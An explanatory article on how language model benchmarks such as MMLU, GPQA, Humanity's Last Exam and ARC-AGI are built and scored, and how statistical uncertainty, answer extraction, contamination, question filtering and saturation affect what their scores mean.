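# How language model benchmarks are designed, scored and reported with statistical uncertainty

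## What a benchmark score is

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure what a model knows or can work out, and to compare models. Each item has an answer key, which is the answer counted as correct, or some other checking rule, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. The published score is usually the percentage of items that the model got right.

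Benchmarks work much like standardized tests, and their results have influenced AI research as a whole. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor result on a speech-to-text benchmark in 1987 helped cause a 25-year slump in the field, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

### Why the same question can get different answers

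A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. If it samples the next word from these probabilities, it picks "the" about a third of the time, and the rest of the text then continues from "the" instead of "all".

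Temperature is a setting that controls how random each token choice is. The model outputs a score for each token, and the software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps, so the choice is close to uniformly random. The following numbers are from the textbook's example.

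| Next token | Raw score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 95% | 59% | 44% | 27% |
| the | 0.9 | 5% | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| your | 0.1 | 0% | 7% | 15% | 24% |
| that | −0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 23% |

The same question often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there.

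The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a shared server, the order depends on how many other requests are in progress. When two tokens are almost tied, this small change can swap them. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips, and the number of requests they process together, can also change a model's answers and therefore its benchmark accuracy, especially in models that write out long reasoning.

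Testers can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not accept the setting, according to the *Day 0 Support* documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many companies' models.

### One question, followed to its score

An invented benchmark item is "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options A) oxygen, B) nitrogen, C) argon and D) carbon dioxide. The answer key is B.

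A harness turns each item into a prompt, the text that the model is to continue, before the model receives it. The harness is the software and settings used to give a model the items, collect its answers and score them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets out the rules of a company that tests models independently, gives a template for this kind of question. The prompt begins with an instruction to answer the multiple-choice question and finish with a line in the form "Answer: A", followed by the question and its four lettered options. The model generates its reply token by token, perhaps a few hundred tokens about the composition of air, and ends with "Answer: B".

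The harness must now extract a single letter from the model's prose response. Artificial Analysis's code searches for the word "Answer", a colon and a capital letter. If it finds none, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. If a pattern matches more than once, the code uses the last match, so when a model changes its answer partway through, the later answer counts. The harness compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A run is one pass through all the items, and its score is the average of these ones and zeros.

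The way answers are extracted from a model's output can affect its score more than the ability being tested. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. On one of its tests, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, blind guessing should score about 25%. Yet Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Epoch AI attributes these scores to poor formatting, and no other explanation seems likely for results so far below chance. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much science the models knew.

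### The choices behind the number

Besides wording the instruction, a tester has to decide whether to put worked examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting (zero-shot means none). The examples seem to help mostly by showing what an answer should look like. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which even examples with wrong answers improved results. Artificial Analysis uses no examples because it expects current models to be able to follow plain directions.

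Reasoning and tool use also affect the score. Some prompts ask the model to think step by step before it answers, and reasoning models do so without being asked. This reasoning uses tokens, and a reply that hits the token limit stops before the final answer. The harness then usually finds nothing to extract and records a 0. Artificial Analysis allows ordinary models 16,384 tokens and reasoning models the maximum their makers permit. A model with a calculator doesn't have to do the arithmetic in an arithmetic test, and one with web search may find the benchmark's answers.

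The tester also decides how many attempts each item gets. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 40 physics problems five times on each model and averages over all the attempts, but runs a 3,000-question knowledge test only once. This is a sensible use of money because repeats matter more for a small test.

Testers use different prompts and temperatures even for a very simple benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used harnesses on GPQA Diamond. Each has its own prompt, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 items. The post also reports that developers' published scores on this benchmark agree with independent runs. In an older case, however, Anthropic reported 65% on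 GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected a difference in settings but found it hard to identify, because testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

The right choices depend on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing AI, advises testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to always use the same scoring for every model, but not necessarily the same prompt and settings. A tester who wants to know the most that a model can do may have to adapt the prompt and settings to it, since testing it with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about its abilities. The model's score then becomes harder to compare with other scores.

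### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model gets 24 of 30 items right. Its score is 80%, which is the mean of twenty-four ones and six zeros. This is like getting 24 heads in 30 tosses of a weighted coin whose chance of heads is unknown. That chance may be 80%, but a coin with a 70% chance of heads gives exactly 24 heads about one time in twelve, so this result isn't enough to rule out 70%.

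The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimated score and the true value. Calculating it starts with the variance, which measures how widely the individual results scatter. Each 1 lies 0.2 above the mean and each 0 lies 0.8 below it. The variance is the average of the squares of these distances over all thirty items, which comes to 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the standard deviation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the simplest standard error of an average as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. Here, that is 0.4 divided by the square root of 30, or about 7.3 percentage points.

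A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the score. For the 30-item test, that is roughly 14 points each way, from 66% to 94%. The 95% is roughly the share of intervals that would contain the true value if someone repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

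Error bars on benchmark charts do not all show the same interval. Epoch AI plots one standard error on either side of the score, an interval that should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

"The true value" is also somewhat ambiguous. NIST points out that a single accuracy figure can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly the items in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The coin calculation suits generalized accuracy, because it is partly luck which thirty questions the benchmark contains. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and chance enters only because the model may answer the same question differently on another day.

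### From the score to a claim

People use benchmark scores to support broader claims, such as that a model "can reason" or "knows medicine". In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of benchmark design, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the steps that connect an ability, which they call the phenomenon, to a claim about it. A task stands in for the ability, a metric turns performance on the task into a number, and the number is used to support the claim.

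Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give a short answer to each problem. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer agrees with the answer key. Suppose the problem is to find how much money a baker has left after selling 12 loaves at 3 dollars each and spending 10 dollars on flour. The correct answer is 26, so a model that answers 26 scores 1, and any other answer scores 0. A developer averages these scores over many problems to get a percentage, and may then announce that the model reasons well about mathematics.

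A model can score 0 on the baker's problem for reasons other than faulty reasoning. It might set up the problem correctly but get 12 times 3 wrong, misread the sentence about flour, or write "twenty-six" when the harness accepts only digits. A score of 1 is also open to doubt, because the model may have seen the problem in training. Bean and colleagues note that models scored markedly lower on a new set of similar problems, probably because GSM8K items were in their training data. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more wary of treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. That distinction seems right, since the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

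Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where testers also had to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. NAAIMES warns that the decision to automate scoring favours abilities that a machine can score easily, which may not be the ones that a tester set out to study.

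The 80% score can mislead in three separate ways. It may be imprecise, so that another run or another thirty questions would have given 70%. It may be incorrect for these items, because the answer keys contain errors or the harness marks right answers as wrong. And the benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. Adding items improves only the precision. A benchmark of ten thousand items with a faulty extraction rule would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number, and one with a perfect harness and answer keys could still test reading even though it is called a reasoning test.

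## How knowledge benchmarks are built and what they measure

What a benchmark score can show depends first on where the questions came from. The paper introducing a benchmark usually describes their source. It is good evidence of what the benchmark was meant to measure and how it was built, but weaker evidence that the method worked, because confirming that takes further checks, often by other researchers. Each of the five benchmarks in this section was built by taking questions from existing exams, asking specialists to write new ones, or paying workers to look up facts.

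### Questions taken from exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU when new tests of language models stayed useful for about a year. MMLU tests subjects that people have to study, because the text used to train models covers them extensively. University students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. An easy one asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. A harder one asks whether a salesman who ignored a "no salesmen" sign can recover damages for injuries from an explosive buried in the driveway.

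Exam questions are easy to obtain, and some human scores already exist because people have sat the exams. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on each exam, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam, and made an "educated guess" where they had no figure. Because the estimate combines top candidates from many different exams, no single person could be expected to match it in all 57 subjects. Untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

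Companies collecting training text can also find these free questions, so a model may have seen an item together with its answer (contamination). Even without contamination, a high MMLU score mainly shows that a model can pick the right answers to exam questions in many subjects. The model may not be able to apply what it knows. Hendrycks and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could recite the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

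By 2024 MMLU no longer separated the leading models well. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023 and that most of the leading models of early to mid 2024 scored 86% to 87%. They built a harder benchmark, also called MMLU-Pro, starting from MMLU's questions. They ran eight small open models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 of its 13,937 questions that more than four models got right. They then added science and engineering problems from a study website and two existing datasets. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions.

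OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the items from four options to ten, but some of the added options were actually correct. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious ones, and human experts reviewed them and removed any that were correct. After this review, 83% of the items still have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

Lucky guesses add less to scores when questions have more options. Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU but only about 11% on MMLU-Pro. Suppose one model knows 60% of the answers, another knows 70%, and both guess the rest. With four options they score 70% and 77.5%, so the ten-point difference in knowledge shrinks to 7.5 points. With ten options they score 64% and 73%, a difference of 9 points. The benefit is smaller if the extra options are so implausible that a model can rule them out without knowing the subject.

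MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning much more than MMLU does. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro when it worked step by step, but 53.5% when it had to answer immediately. On MMLU, working step by step raised its score by only 1.5 points. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge. The mix of subjects also changed, because the filter removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. The estimate that human experts would score 89.8% on MMLU therefore doesn't apply to MMLU-Pro, and the main text of the paper gives no human baseline for the new benchmark.

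### Questions written by specialists

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA (Google-Proof Q&A). *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey of such tests, reports that highly skilled and motivated non-experts scored 34% with web access, only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is fairly strong evidence that the questions were hard to look up at the time.

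The same survey estimates GPQA's "objectivity" at 74%, based on experts' assessments. If that estimate is right, around a quarter of the questions may not have an answer that other specialists would accept.

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, chosen partly because experts agreed on the answers. Its answer keys should therefore be more reliable, but its score describes only hard, specialist-written questions on which specialists agree. The subset probably leaves out many obscure or disputed questions, and a model could do worse on those. Selection also raises the human baseline. If an expert's correct answers help questions get into the subset, that expert will score better on them than on new questions of the same kind.

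Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) drew on many more specialists for *Humanity's Last Exam*, collecting questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

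The exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, and the organizers keep another set private to check whether models have been tuned to the public one. About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. The rest are multiple choice with at least five options. About 14% of all questions include an image. Mathematics has the largest share, at 45% of the text-only questions according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by language models. A model that is unusually good at mathematics can therefore get a good overall score with much weaker knowledge of other fields.

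Reviewers with graduate degrees judged the questions in two rounds. They did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the accuracy of many answers depended largely on the contributor. After release, the organizers paid people to report errors and had students solve a sample of questions in full. The organizers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

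Phan and colleagues report no human score. *ReThinker* puts human experts above 90% on average, but this is hard to believe if experts dispute about 15% of the answer keys. It is also unclear who these experts would be, since nobody specializes in a hundred subjects. Phan and colleagues think a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but would not be enough to show that a model can do research on its own.

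### Short questions about facts

SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall a single fact, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It has no answer options, so blind guessing scores close to zero. OpenAI paid workers to write the 4,326 questions, each with a link to a supporting web page (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Every question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time. For instance, a question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify the season.

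A second worker answered each question without seeing the first worker's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third worker then answered 1,000 of the finished questions and agreed with the answer key on 94.4%. This suggests that most of the answers are right, but it is not a fair human baseline for a model working from memory, because the workers could look things up.

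A model with a high SimpleQA score remembers many obscure facts. Wei and colleagues leave open whether it would also make fewer factual mistakes in a long piece of writing.

SimpleQA also shows that a benchmark's design paper can miss problems with its questions. Wei and colleagues list diversity among its main properties, and their chart shows a wide spread of topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions with one another and found 119 about the founding dates of towns in Colombia. A model that knew Colombian local history would gain up to 2.7 points. Many other questions were also near copies, probably because the same worker had written them. Haas and colleagues removed near copies and questions with disputed answers and balanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions.

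### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Builders often test draft questions on existing models and drop the easy ones. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Humanity's Last Exam was stricter and tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

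Filtering is sensible because a question that every model answers correctly can't help to rank them. But it lowers the scores of the models used as filters more than the scores of others. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 450 in common. If a builder removes every question A answers correctly, 400 remain. A now scores 0% and B scores 37.5% (150 of 400), even though they did equally well on the full set.

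The launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam fit this pattern. The four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, while o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model that was not a filter, scored 13.4%. Part of that gap may be real progress, but the scores alone can't show how much. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The filter models scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Because the filter lowered the starting scores, the rise from them to the scores of today's models overstates how much models have improved.

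Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing datasets separately with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that the classifiers mostly got right, and repeated this until few such questions remained. On one dataset, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80% to 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

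Scores fell for nearly all models, so the filtered questions were harder. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. If this also holds for current systems, a new model from the same family as a filter model could be at a disadvantage. The models in the experiment were much smaller than today's, and the method was more aggressive than asking a model each question once, so the effect on a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam could well be weaker. As a simple check, Wei and colleagues ran Claude models, which had played no part in the filtering, on SimpleQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were also hard for models from outside OpenAI.

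Filtering also tends to keep faulty questions. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the filter model can answer 90% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about a third, and human reviewers have to find them. Similarly, Phang and colleagues found that their filtered sets contained an unusually large share of questions on which people had disagreed about the answer.

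The last steps in building SimpleQA Verified show the size of the effect on a real benchmark. As Haas and colleagues corrected the answers and removed ambiguous questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4. To keep the test difficult, they then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, and the same model's score fell to 55.6.

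MMLU-Pro's filter is less of a problem for comparing leading models, because its eight filter models were small and already far behind them.

### Which benchmarks are saturated

People often call a benchmark saturated when scores get close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, uses the word for scores of 98% or more on several difficult tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the top models' scores to be both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable. That ceiling can be well below 100% if some answer keys are wrong. When the top models are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated.

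The study measures the first condition with an index from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is divided by the standard error of that gap to give R, and the index is exp(−R²). A gap that is small relative to its standard error gives an index near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For example, if a benchmark had 10,000 items, the formula would treat it as if it had 100. If the best model scored 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the standard error of the gap would be 4.6 points and the index would be 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation. With all 10,000 items, the standard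 error would be 0.46 points and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full item counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29 out of 60.

The study also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

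*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' published results for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and averages them, giving stronger models more weight. The best models score higher than these averages. The table compares the averages and other later results with the best score in each benchmark's own paper.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
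|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49% (2020) | Over 90%, leading models by 2025 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73% (2024) | 83%, weighted average to April 2026 |
| SimpleQA | 43% (2024) | 50%, weighted average to April 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13% (2025) | 55.5%, Claude Fable 5 in 2026 |

MMLU is saturated. Leading models score above the estimate for human experts, and their scores were already close together by 2024. MMLU-Pro is probably close to saturation for the leading models. Among the models that Zhu and colleagues studied, the middle 80% of scores span only 14 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 46 on SimpleQA and 30 on Humanity's Last Exam.

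GPQA Diamond is probably saturated or nearly so. Even the open model gpt-oss averaged up to 80% in Epoch AI's tests, and the best models of 2026 are considerably stronger. With only 198 questions, the test also stops distinguishing between strong models before they reach the maximum score. At a score of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test can't reliably separate a model that scores 90% from one that scores 93%.

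SimpleQA still separates models in general, because its scores vary widely and average only 50%. Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated either, though it may be less useful for comparing the best models. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists Claude Fable 5 first on this benchmark with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the order of these two could be due to chance. Newer models have come out since, so the top score is probably higher now.

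Published scores on Humanity's Last Exam often conflict because testers run it in different ways. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly for this reason. Some leaderboards mix scores on the full exam with scores on only its text questions, and many leave out models that use tools. Zhu and colleagues' average of 38% may include models that could search the web. Web search changes what the exam measures, because its builders tried to exclude questions that a quick search could answer.

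## How reasoning benchmarks are built and what they measure

A reasoning benchmark should contain problems that a model has to work out instead of answering from memory, as it can on a knowledge benchmark. This is hard to ensure because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the solution or a very similar problem. Designers have tried school and competition mathematics, new research-level problems, mixtures of logic and language tasks, and puzzles unlike anything in the training text. Scores on all of these also depend on other abilities, such as reading or arithmetic.

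### School and competition mathematics

Many mathematics problems take several steps to solve but have one short answer, so they suit automatic scoring. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), a paper about a benchmark based on a detective game, lists two mathematics benchmarks that were long the standard tests: GSM8K, with 8,500 grade-school problems, and MATH, with 12,500 problems from American competitions.

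OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021 and set aside 1,319 of its problems for testing. A typical problem, like the earlier one about the baker, needs only easy arithmetic, and much of the difficulty is in turning the story into the right sums. OpenAI gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who got 60% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% in 2024, and the benchmark is now saturated. Some of that 96% may come from memorized answers, since all the problems and answers are public.

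MATH, also from 2021, has 5,000 test problems in seven areas, including algebra, geometry and probability. A fairly easy problem might be to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 but not by 4 (the answer is 25). Answers can be fractions or formulas, so the harness has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. The human baseline comes from six university students who each tried 20 problems. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, missing the rest through arithmetic slips. The best models scored about 7% when MATH was released. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 got about 95% on a sample of 500 problems, so MATH is saturated too.

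Testers then began using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The organizers write two new exams a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing almost never works and the harness can extract answers with few errors. Students typically solve about a third of the problems.

One AIME-style problem is to find the last three digits of 7^2026. A student without a calculator can notice that the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps. Since 2026 is 6 more than a multiple of 20, the answer is the last three digits of 7^6, which are 649. A model that can run code can get the same answer with one short command, without using this pattern. An AIME score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether the model had tools.

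New AIME problems each year protect against contamination only for a while, because solutions appear online soon after the contest and later models may train on them. The year's two exams have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The same model's score can also move by several points from one run to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered all 30 of the 2025 problems correctly in December 2025, so later models cannot score higher on that year's exams.

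### Original research-level problems

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, ranging from hard undergraduate work to early research. Tier 4 originally added 50 problems that could take a specialist days or weeks.

A program has to be able to check the answers, so most are large numbers or exact mathematical expressions. For example, a problem might give the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 and ask how many points it has over a finite field (a number system with a limited number of elements, in this case 5¹⁸). The answer is 3,814,708,984,376. Nobody would guess that number, and a computer can't try every possible point in a reasonable time, but someone who knows the right theory can calculate it in a few lines.

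This format leaves out proof, which is most of what research mathematicians do. A model might work out some small cases, spot a pattern and extend it to the right number without being able to show why the pattern holds. Models can also run Python code while they work, so the score partly measures programming.

At least one other mathematician reviews each problem for correctness and for shortcuts that would make the answer guessable. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, and about one problem in 20 contained an error. For a human baseline, it gave 23 problems to eight teams of mathematicians and students, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. These results underestimate what experts can do, since few people specialize in the right fields and some of the problems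 take much longer than the time allowed.

Epoch AI published only a dozen of the 350 problems, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds a smaller set from OpenAI to check for overfitting. Many of the mathematicians learned about OpenAI's role only after the company announced a high score for its o3 model in December 2024. Other laboratories could reasonably see OpenAI's access as an unfair advantage, even if OpenAI never trained on the problems.

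When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, and calls the tier saturated. Access to the problems is unlikely to be the main reason for this score, because OpenAI's models have also solved long-standing open math problems, which had no solutions to leak.

### Mixed logic and language tasks

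BIG-Bench Hard tests many kinds of reasoning. Researchers at Google and Stanford built it in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of people had contributed. They kept 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. Its 6,511 items are all public, and the answers are either multiple choice or short strings that must match exactly.

In one task, a model has to put things in order. For example, if Ben is ahead of Ana in a queue and Chloe is behind Ana, then Chloe is last. In other tasks, a model has to evaluate a chain of true-or-false statements, sort words alphabetically, recognize sarcasm or recommend a film. The overall score is an average of all these, so it mixes logic with English usage and popular culture, and two models with the same score could have very different strengths.

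On BIG-Bench Hard, the average human rater scored 68% and the best 94%. Models did badly at first, partly because they had to answer immediately. When allowed to write out its steps, OpenAI's Codex model beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. By 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% overall, about as well as the best raters. Google DeepMind therefore replaced each task with a harder one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025), on which the best model at launch scored 45%. BIG-Bench Hard is saturated, and developers now rarely report it for their leading models.

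### Unfamiliar puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest of them, turned upside down. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get every cell right, usually within two attempts.

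The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge. But people see coloured squares, while language models usually receive rows of digits that stand for the colours, so a model's score also depends on how well it recognizes shapes in those rows.

ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles and 200 hidden ones. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly competition based on the ARC-AGI series. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. It has 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the third version, puts the average solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2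 puzzle.

Computers can solve some of the puzzles by trying many possible rules. The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20% this way, with a library of hand-written operations. More recently, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The paper presents this as evidence that symbolic programs can reason flexibly. It also means part of an ARC-AGI score can come from a good list of likely rules, possibly written by people.

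Both grid benchmarks are now close to saturation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles explains part of the earlier progress by leading models. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles then contain little that is new to the model, even though nobody has leaked them.

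As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC-AGI, so the model had clearly learned about ARC-AGI in training. This is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public, and it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice on similar puzzles.

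### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. In a typical game, a player might press a key and see a block move, find that a wall disappears when the block touches a certain square, and work out that the block has to reach the far corner. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

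An in-house studio built the games and tried to avoid letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. It made 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder. It designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. Half of the hidden games are semi-private, for testing models over the internet, and the other half are fully private, for the competition.

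The score measures how efficiently a model plays as well as how far it gets. For each completed level, the harness computes

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 gets 100% for the level and one that takes 20 gets 25%. The harness stops a model that reaches five times the baseline. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but bonuses can't make up for levels the model did not complete. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of the next two and then gets stuck has completed 60% of the levels but scores 15%.

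Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, which does not imply that a typical person would score 100%. The "human baseline" in the formula is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

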